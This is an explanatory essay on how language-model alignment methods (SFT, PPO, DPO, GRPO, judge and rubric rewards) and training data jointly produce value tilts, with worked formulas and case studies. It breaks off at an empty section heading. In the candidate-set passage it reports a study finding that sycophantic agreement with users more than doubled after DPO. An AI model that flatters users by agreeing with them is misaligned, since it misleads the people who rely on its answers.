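# Why the line between training algorithm and training data blurs when language models are aligned

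## How language models are aligned, and which choices are neither algorithm nor data

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, one fragment at a time. Alignment training turns it into an assistant that behaves as its developers intend. The assistant often leans one way on contested issues. For example, it may write more warmly about raising immigration than about cutting it, or refuse to take sides on abortion where another model would argue a position. People usually attribute such a lean to either the training algorithm (the mathematical procedure that adjusts the network) or the training data (the texts and judgements that the procedure works on). But developers also make decisions that don't fit neatly into either category, such as whether raters see one answer or two, and which questions to use in training.

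A measurable lean of this kind is a *value tilt*. Suppose a developer puts a hundred questions about immigration to a model before and after post-training (all the training that follows the first, general stage) and sorts the answers by the side they take. The figures are invented:

| | Supporting | Neutral | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| After post-training | 45% | 45% | 10% |

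If a model's supporting and opposing answers balance at first, and supporting answers later outnumber opposing ones by 45 to 10, the model has acquired a lean. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures values in a similar way. The researchers put 550 questions on 11 topics to a model, draw five answers to each, and have OpenAI's GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's "value" on a topic is the set of these probabilities averaged over the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and reported 92% agreement with GPT-4o. The measure also picks up a shift toward neutrality, which not everybody would call a lean.

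### From raw text to imitation

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns from a huge collection of text to predict each token, or text fragment, from the ones before it. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective as maximising the sum of $\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ over all tokens $x_i$ of the text. A model with only this training continues text by imitating its sources, including their toxic, biased or false parts, and does not reliably do what a user asks.

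Commercial laboratories publish few details, so open projects give the best view of current practice. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and release the data and intermediate versions along with the final models. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents.

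Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers to given prompts. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives that answer. Seen as such a distribution over answers, the model under training goes by the name of the *policy*. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

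which simply makes the given answers more probable. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, the SFT set holds about 2.27 million examples, and other language models, among them QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers. Ettinger and colleagues then filtered the examples. Alongside unclear licences and endless repetition, their list of grounds for removal includes reasoning that reflects Chinese political values. No other country's politics appear on that list. Here is a decision about values in the middle of what looks like routine data cleaning, and at this stage it plainly counts as data.

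### Comparisons and the score fitted to them

Imitation requires somebody to write a good answer, but people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. The next step in the classic procedure, as described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is therefore to collect comparisons. The SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt, a rater marks one as preferred, and the developers store the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied this procedure to GPT-3, using human comparisons of answers to prompts that users had submitted through OpenAI's API.

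The rater need not be a person. Jiang and colleagues also count judgements by language models and preferences based on a rule of thumb, such as that bigger models write better answers. The Olmo 3 team used both. For much of their preference data, they took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, without comparing the two. For another part, a GPT model judged answers from a pool of models.

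To get from stored comparisons to something that can grade new answers, developers fit a *reward model*, a network that gives any answer a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. The first answer has a 73% chance whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11. Fitting the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same choices if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The comparisons therefore don't determine how good either answer is in absolute terms.

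### The general objective

The next stage trains the policy to write answers that score well. The long-standing method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm: the current model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the parameters in small steps towards higher scores. Left alone, this would drive the model into odd corners where the reward model's scores no longer mean anything, or collapse its variety into a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a *reference model*, normally the one that SFT left behind. The whole aim reads

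$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The objective is the average reward for the policy's answers to prompts drawn from the collection $D$, minus $\beta$ times the policy's distance from the reference model. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers.

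The invented immigration figures illustrate the penalty if we treat supporting, neutral and opposing answers as the only possible ones. The reference model gives them 20, 60 and 20% of the time. A policy that gives them 45, 45 and 10% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.17 from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.017, so the shift improves the objective if it raises the average reward by more than that. With $\beta = 1$ the average reward would have to rise by more than about 0.17.

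Each symbol stands for something that somebody chose, though the same person seldom chose them all. The last column of the table shows how practitioners would normally classify each one.

| Symbol | What it is | Who sets it | Usual heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | the prompts, and how often each kind appears | the team that collects, filters and mixes prompts | data |
| $y \sim \pi_\theta$ | the answers that training uses | the designer of the method, who decides that the current model writes them | algorithm, though the answers are texts |
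| $r$ | the reward | raters and the authors of their guidelines, through the comparisons; engineers, through the choice of Bradley-Terry, a program that checks answers, or a judge's instructions | divided: comparisons as data, the rest mostly as algorithm |
| $\beta$ | the strength of the penalty | the engineer who tunes the run | algorithm |
| KL | the way of measuring distance | the designer of the method | algorithm |
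| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | the model to stay close to | whoever chose the pretraining and SFT data, usually without this use in mind | algorithm, as part of the loss |

The reference model, in the last row, is hard to classify as either algorithm or data. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats both the reward model and the reference model as fixed while the policy changes. In the code, the reference model is just a frozen network that returns probabilities, but those probabilities come from training on text that somebody selected.

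Two laboratories could run identical PPO code on identical comparisons with an identical $\beta$ and still optimize different objectives. Suppose the first did its SFT on neutral answers and has the 20/60/20 reference model, while the second used answers friendlier to immigration and has a reference model at 45/45/10. Moving to a 45/45/10 distribution incurs a KL penalty of 0.017 for the first laboratory and none for the second. An engineer comparing the programs would say that the algorithms are the same, while someone comparing the loss functions with all their numbers filled in would say that they differ. Both would be right, because they disagree only about whether $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ counts as an input or as part of the procedure.

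### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model and without fresh answers. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has a known exact solution, in which the best policy is a reweighted copy of the reference model. They turn that solution around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + (\text{a term that depends only on } x).$$

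The leftover term is hard to compute. It is also harmless, because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and the term cancels. What remains is a loss that a program can evaluate directly on stored comparisons. Write $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which an answer has become more or less probable than it was under the reference model. Then

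$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that the winner beats the loser is 50%. If training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the implied chance with $\beta = 0.1$ is still only about 53%, so further updates continue to raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

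This loss has no explicit KL term. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the constraint enters implicitly through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss can depend on earlier data even more directly than in PPO. When the model that produced the stored answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fit a reference model to the *preferred* answers in the comparison set. Those answers then serve both as training data and, through the fitted reference model, as part of the loss function.

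In Olmo 3, training on the same winning answers had opposite effects under two losses. Further SFT on these answers, which came from Qwen3 32B, lowered a development model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a losing answer from the small Qwen model, raised it to 72.9. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following, so the result does not concern values. But it does make it hard to say what the winning answers teach a model without specifying how the training uses them. Pairing each good answer with a bad one is also as much a part of the method as of the data.

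### Rewards from checkers, judges and rubrics

Since about 2025, reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards has become a routine further stage. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls it a standard stage of post-training. The reward $r$ now comes from a program or a language model judge instead of a network fitted to comparisons. For a mathematics problem, a program checks the final result against a known one and returns 1 or 0. For code, the program runs tests. Open-ended chat has no such check, so Ettinger and colleagues have another language model, Qwen3 32B, score the answer between 0 and 1. Such a judge may also use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are often weighted yes-or-no questions.

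The algorithm behind the Olmo 3 stage builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and each answer counts by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j).$$

Training makes answers with positive $A_i$ more probable and those with negative $A_i$ less probable. If all answers in the group earn the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

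Ettinger and colleagues also drop the KL term, which they describe as common practice, and the Nemotron experiments omit it too. This sets $\beta = 0$ in the general objective, which removes the reference model from the formula. Earlier data then affect the result through the starting parameters, which for Olmo 3 come from DPO, and through the answers the starting model tends to write. The choice of $\beta$ therefore determines whether the data of one stage enter the next stage's loss or only shape its starting point.

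The order of stages also varies among the open models listed in *Represented but misread* (2026). OLMo 2 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 does reinforcement learning before DPO and adds a final alignment stage, and one variant of Olmo 3 goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA mixes reward sources within a stage, sending each sample to either a checking program or a reward model depending on its task.

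The final stage of Apertus 1.5 departs furthest from the textbook sequence. As *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes it, the model answers a prompt, and a judge model compares the answer with a written charter and comments on how it could follow the charter more closely. The model then learns from its own answers in light of those comments. The developers chose value-laden safety prompts because the charter affects those answers most, and only the 8-billion-parameter release includes this stage. *Apertus* (2025), which covers the earlier version, prints the charter. Its preamble invokes Switzerland's constitutional values and democratic traditions and presents the charter's principles as concrete criteria for training. The charter states values openly, but it is unclear whether it counts as data, because the model being trained may never have to imitate a sentence of it.

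### The choices in between

Ettinger and colleagues define a recipe as "training data and method", and their report mostly keeps the two apart, naming the datasets and the training framework separately. But they describe one kind of decision, choosing which prompts to train on, as part of the data in one place and part of the algorithm in another. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they had the starting model attempt each reinforcement-learning prompt eight times and removed those it solved in more than 62.5% of attempts. They describe this filter as a step in building the dataset. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they reused the prompts that had passed the smaller model's filter and relied on a rule that fills each batch only with prompts whose answers earn differing rewards. They list this rule among their improvements to the algorithm. Both procedures keep a model from practising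 on what it can already do, and both change which prompts influence it.

Six choices recur in this territory, and a value tilt could enter by any of them.

The *comparison format* determines whether a rater picks the better of two answers, ranks several, or scores each one. Jiang and colleagues observe that relative judgements come naturally to people but carry less information than absolute ones, which are harder to collect.

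The *candidate set* is the set of answers a rater sees for one prompt, and it limits what the rater can prefer. The Olmo 3 team found that their GPT-judged pairs gave no gain over their older preference data when nearly all the candidates came from strong models. They saw a gain only after including answers from weak models and using the worst answer as the loser. Such choices can also affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed elevated through reinforcement learning. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to a lower rate than training on only the pairs of strong and weak Qwen answers. The two sets differ both in their candidates and in who decided the winner, so the comparison cannot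 show which difference caused the effect.

The *number of turns* determines whether a judgement covers a single reply or a longer conversation. The two conversations in each of Olmo 3's multi-turn pairs differ only in the last turn. This avoids giving the judge an ambiguous task, but it also means the comparison doesn't cover the earlier turns.

The *prompt distribution* determines which questions the model trains on and how often each kind appears. Ettinger and colleagues capped one source of real user conversations at 35% of their preference prompts, drew on experience to build nine candidate mixtures, and chose one by its benchmark results. They also noticed that adding coding prompts lowered coding scores, so the subject of a prompt doesn't reliably predict what a model will learn from it.

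A *rubric* expresses somebody's idea of a good answer as criteria that a judge can apply thousands of times. People write rubrics, as they often write data, but a rubric serves as $r$ in the objective.

*On-policy sampling* means training on answers that the current version of the model writes. Those answers do not exist until the algorithm runs, and a different $\beta$ or starting model would produce different ones, so part of the data is an output of the algorithm.

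People who try to explain a value tilt take one of three positions. Some hold that the tilt comes from the data, the raters and the guidelines, and that the algorithm only passes it on. Others hold that the algorithm adds a tilt of its own. That added tilt would be structural, meaning that it would persist when developers replaced the data, raters and guidelines. A third group considers the question badly posed, arguing that algorithm and data produce the tilt jointly and that there is no generally valid way to divide it between them.

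## The view that the tilt comes from data, raters and guidelines

The formulas for SFT, PPO and DPO work on probabilities and scores, and contain no term for immigration or abortion. People who trace value tilts to data therefore argue that if a model comes to favour one side of a contested issue, it must have learned that side from people's writing or judgements. The argument is older than today's chatbots and became widely known through a dispute about photographs.

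### The dispute over PULSE

In June 2020 researchers at Duke University released PULSE, a system that turns a pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one. It generates a realistic face that would look like the input if shrunk, rather than recovering the original. When a Twitter user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, PULSE produced a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, commented, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." The network behind PULSE had learned from mostly white faces, and LeCun predicted that exactly the same system, trained on a dataset from Senegal, would make everyone look African.

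Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied to LeCun, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She pointed him to a tutorial in which, according to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, she had argued that fairness involves society as well as datasets and mathematics. LeCun answered that he had never said *only* data causes bias, just that it did in the case of PULSE. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reproduces much of the exchange, including his list of causes of societal bias in machine learning. The list starts with the data and "how it's collected and formatted", and also includes the features, the architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy a system. By that wording, the decision to show raters two answers instead of one would count as data.

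LeCun's Senegal example keeps the system and changes the data. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher in the thread, proposed keeping the data and changing the loss. He wrote that a system trained on the whole American population will make almost everyone look white if its loss is based on squared error, but might make more people look black if it is based on absolute error. Neither man ran his experiment, though the Duke team came closer to running LeCun's. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that the team blamed racially unbalanced training data and retrained the system on a more diverse set. Its accuracy with respect to race then ranged from 79 to 90%. That fits LeCun's diagnosis, but the remaining errors, in 10 to 21% of cases, may have other causes.

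As a remedy, LeCun also suggested equalising how often each category of face appears during training. Alex Rubinsteyn objected that this, too, is an algorithmic choice, and that data and algorithm are not easily separable here. For a language model, the same remedy would mean changing the prompt distribution.

### Defenders of the view for language models

James Betker, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the most sweeping version of this view in a blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). He wrote that how a model behaves is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and so not by its architecture, settings or optimizer. His evidence was that image generators of quite different designs, trained for long enough on the same dataset, end up producing the same images. But those generators were all trained to reproduce the distribution of their training data. Preference training instead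 pushes a model towards answers that are preferred over others, so the convergence Betker saw need not carry over to it.

More recent statements are milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls preference data "the engine of preference fine-tuning". He says developers use recorded preferences as a stand-in because nobody can write down what people want from a model as a loss function. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe preference data as the foundation of alignment and say developers have little idea what it contains.

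Abeba Birhane rejects the strong version in her entry on algorithmic bias for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which discusses the slogan "bias in, bias out" under the heading of myths. She also lists the loss function as a source of bias. If it counts all errors equally and one group is rare in the data, the model can do well overall while serving that group badly. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker also argues that design choices can make a bias worse.

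### The label-swap argument

The DPO loss allows a more exact argument for the data view. Swapping the winner and the loser in every stored pair swaps the two answers in the formula and changes nothing else. The loss treats "supports immigration" and "opposes immigration" alike, so any tilt in the result has to come from the labels.

The gradient, which tells the program how to change the parameters, makes this precise. For one pair, let $m = \beta\,[\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(y_l)]$ be the margin by which the model currently favours the winner. Then

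$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so $m = 0$ and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is one half for every pair. Swapping the labels therefore only reverses the sign of the bracket, and the first update has the same size but the opposite direction.

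After that the symmetry can break. In the earlier example, where training had doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's with $\beta = 0.1$, the original label has a weight of about 0.47 and the swapped label about 0.53, so the two updates point in opposite directions but differ in size. The two training runs also drift to different parameters. If a model were a table with one adjustable number per answer, the runs would still mirror each other throughout. In a neural network, all answers share the same parameters, so each update changes the effect of the next, and the loss does not guarantee that two runs starting in opposite directions will move equally far.

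Even a perfectly symmetric run would not make the labels solely responsible for the outcome. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that DPO would reach if training minimised the loss completely. They assume that winners and losers are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, and obtain

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

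Swapping the labels turns the fraction upside down but leaves the reference model and $\beta$ where they were. Imagine a reference model that supports immigration in 70% of its answers and opposes it in the rest. The raters lean slightly the same way: 55% of the winners are supportive, against 45% of the losers. The formula gives these shares of supportive answers:

| $\beta$ | Original labels | Swapped labels |
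|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 4% |

The labels determine whether the share rises or falls from 70%, as the data view predicts. But $\beta$ determines whether a slight lean among raters stays slight in the model's answers or becomes nearly unanimous, and with $\beta = 1$ the model still leans towards support after every label is reversed. A defender of the data view can reply that the reference model's lean came from earlier data, but earlier data does not explain $\beta$, which an engineer sets.

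### What preference datasets contain

If labels supply the direction, a tilt should be detectable in the dataset before training. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to detect one in *Value Imprint*. They built a scheme of seven value categories from articles in nine journals, mostly philosophy journals. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness. In a trial on 200 conversations, their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The team trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People who checked 500 of its decisions found 84% correct.

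In the hand-labelled sample, 37% of conversations fell under information seeking and 31% under wisdom and knowledge. Justice and human or animal rights came last with 3%. These figures show what people talked about but give little evidence of which way raters leaned. On the full HH-RLHF dataset, the classifier put 33.84% of the preferred texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones under wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% of each under justice and rights. The method was very unlikely to find a difference, because the two texts in a pair are identical up to the last reply and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each, so its two inputs may often have been nearly the same.

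Movva and colleagues looked at the differences between the answers instead. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each difference with a few recurring features, here about four out of 32. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much a feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. They used seven datasets and left out questions with objectively correct answers. Predictions based on the features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance.

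| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | keeps a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
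| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, and they vote against refusals that the raters for the HH-RLHF dataset reward. A laboratory could run the same training code on each dataset and expect the resulting models to respond differently to harmful requests.

The researchers tested this by swapping some of the labels. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which one answer refused and the other typically supplied unsafe content, switched the winner and loser, and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The other scores stayed within the margin of error. The prompts, answers and loss were the same, so the change came from the labels. This is strong evidence for the data view, though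 the experiment tested a reward model and not a finished assistant.

The sustainability figure shows that a lean in the labels can differ from the raters' own values. Three quarters of the Community Alignment raters place themselves on the left or in the centre, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that the answers brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant, which is what the raters were penalizing. A reward model may still learn to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

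### The quality of winning and losing answers

Pan and colleagues tested whether the winning or the losing answer in a comparison has more effect on DPO training. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT and used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. In one series of runs they kept the best answer as the winner and varied the loser, and in another they kept the worst answer as the loser and varied the winner. The differences were clearest on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On the larger of two prompt sets, improving the winners raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5, while varying the losers moved it only between 33.6 and 36.5.

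Better winners also widen the gap between the two answers, so the researchers separated the two effects. A wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the winners were held fixed, while better winners added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant. DPO with fixed winners and freshly generated losers scored 37.6, against 35.8 for plain SFT on the winners, so the preference method added little beyond SFT in that setting.

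In the Olmo 3 results, by contrast, SFT on the winning answers lowered the average score, while DPO on the same answers raised it. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues began with a weak model, which scored 12.7 before DPO and had much to gain from imitation. Their finding may hold only where the winners are clearly better than what the model already writes. It also concerns quality, as judged by a reward model trained on somebody's preferences. Two equally well-written answers on abortion can take opposite sides, and none of the study's runs varied which side the answers took.

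### What written guidelines settle

A developer can decide a question of value in the instructions it gives raters, before any rater has seen an answer. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes such a decision about requests for something dangerous, where helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflict. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The finished models usually did what users asked even where harm could follow, which the researchers called perhaps the models' greatest limitation. One would expect this behaviour from the training instructions, but OpenAI did not train a second model with the priorities reversed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

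The same instructions can also produce quite different data. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked raters to start "values-guided" conversations. PRISM drew answers from 21 models, and the answers to a question about abortion or religion differed mainly in whether the model engaged with it. Community Alignment told a single model to write four answers with diverse values, and those answers differed in substance. A rater following the same guidelines could therefore express a view about evasiveness in PRISM and about social justice in Community Alignment.

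Movva and colleagues write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities, for the prompt $p$, the two answers $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the label $y$:

$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p).$$

The raters' judgements enter through the last factor but depend on the other two. If both answers to every prompt express secular values, or both express traditional ones, the labels cannot show which values the raters prefer. This may partly explain why Bhatia and colleagues saw ordinary preference data change a model's values so little. Raters must also choose either A or B, so they cannot reject both answers or say that one is only slightly better.

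Whether the evidence supports the data view therefore depends on what its defenders mean by data. If they mean only the labels and the guidelines behind them, the sustainability result is evidence against their view, because the lean there came from a mismatch between prompts and answers. If they also mean the prompts, the candidate answers and the form of the question, as LeCun's phrase about collecting and formatting suggests, the evidence is much more favourable. But "data" then includes decisions that the designer of the training method makes, such as telling one model to write four answers with diverse values.

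## The view that the algorithm adds a tilt of its own

### Hooker's argument about model design

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Hooker disputes what she calls the "surprisingly sticky" belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset and adds no harm of its own. She objects that models with different designs learn different things from the same data. A typical dataset has a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones, and design choices affect how much a model learns from the tail.

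The length of training is one such choice. Networks tend to learn easy and common examples first, so a short run can leave a model accurate on common cases and poor on rare ones. Compression, which removes or rounds a network's parameters so that it needs fewer computing resources, can likewise preserve accuracy on common cases while reducing it on rare ones.

Hooker's other example is differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in the data. It caps each example's influence on an update and adds random noise. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* describes a gender classifier trained this way that was much less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than in a model trained without the privacy protection. When a group has few examples, each one must have a strong effect for the model to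 learn the group well, and the cap prevents that.

Hooker also doubts that developers can repair the data instead. They would have to know in advance which features cause the harm, and label those features and all their proxies. *Bias in the Machine?* adds that developers rarely meet either condition. Likewise, a laboratory that wanted to rebalance its preference data on immigration would first have to notice the problem, and then label the stance of every answer.

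These examples concern accuracy, though. A classifier that fails on rare faces has learned too little about them, which is different from favoring some values over others. Hooker's argument applies to value tilts only if training treats minority opinions much as it treats rare faces.

### Whether an algorithm can be biased

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) asks whether it makes sense to call an algorithm biased. She thinks people talk past each other because they use "algorithm" in several senses. In the narrowest sense, an algorithm is a piece of mathematics or logic, and it sounds absurd to call that biased. In the broadest, it is a whole decision system with its social setting, such as a police force's use of face recognition, which can obviously be biased. Stinson chooses a sense in between, in which an algorithm is a set of rules for a specific task.

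Stinson's simplest example is alphabetical order. Toronto-area school boards used it in 2020 to assign pupils to online classes, but they did not hire enough teachers in time, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The same rule harms nobody at a conference registration desk. Stinson points out that LeCun's remedy, fixing the dataset, would mean giving people new surnames in this case.

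"Bias" is ambiguous too. In statistics it neutrally describes a systematic deviation, while in ethics it means unfair discrimination. A measured value tilt is a bias only in the statistical sense until somebody shows that it wrongs someone.

Stinson then distinguishes where a bias arises from who is responsible for it. A bias can arise in the choice of problem, the collection of data, the design of the algorithm, the building of the model or its use. Knowing where it arose does not tell us whom to blame, and the programmers' good intentions don't show that the model is unbiased. She argues that in the British case the historical exam results were complete and reasonable to use, and that the fault lay in the model, which tied pupils' grades so closely to their school's record that nobody could receive an A* at a school that had never had one.

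Her point is clearer in a case without social data. The *k*-means algorithm sorts points into *k* clusters by minimising their distances from the cluster centres. Suppose the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, and *k* is 2. The algorithm puts both centres in the large group, because that reduces the total distance most, and leaves the small group far from either. With a modified objective, each group gets a centre. The data are the same, so the difference must come from the objective. Like Birhane, Stinson criticises objectives that maximise average accuracy, because they tend to favour the majority.

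### Solving the KL-penalised objective

Alignment training also maximises an average, the expected reward minus the KL penalty. To see what this does to minority opinions, take one prompt and write the objective as a sum over answers:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Because $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

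$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The values in the lower half of that fraction do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z,\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. $\pi^*$ is the reference distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which is called exponential tilting.

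With only two answers, A and B, $Z$ cancels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A. If $p$ is the share of raters who prefer A, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time, but raters prefer B by 60 to 40. The reference odds for A are 9 to 1, and the raters' odds are 2 to 3. With $\beta=1$, multiplying the two gives odds of 6 to 1, so the tuned model gives A about 86% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the raters' odds are first raised to the tenth power, which makes them about 0.017, and A falls to 13.5%.

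| Reference model's share of A | Raters preferring A | $\beta$ | Final share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 1 | 86% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.1 | 13.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.1 | 2% |

The two sides balance at a $\beta$ of about 0.18, and the reference model's lean outweighs the raters' above that value. The finished model's split matches the raters' only in the third row.

In the last row, a 60–40 preference becomes about 98–2. With $\beta=1$, nearly unanimous raters would have produced the same model, because the formula depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$. Someone who sees only the finished model therefore cannot tell whether its lean came from strong agreement among raters or from a small $\beta$.

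Lower values of $\beta$ are typical. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. In its example, 80% of raters prefer one answer, and with $\beta=0.1$ the best policy gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this, because the formula describes the result of training a perfectly flexible network for an unlimited time. How close the model gets to that result depends partly on the length of training, which is Hooker's first example.

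### Preference collapse

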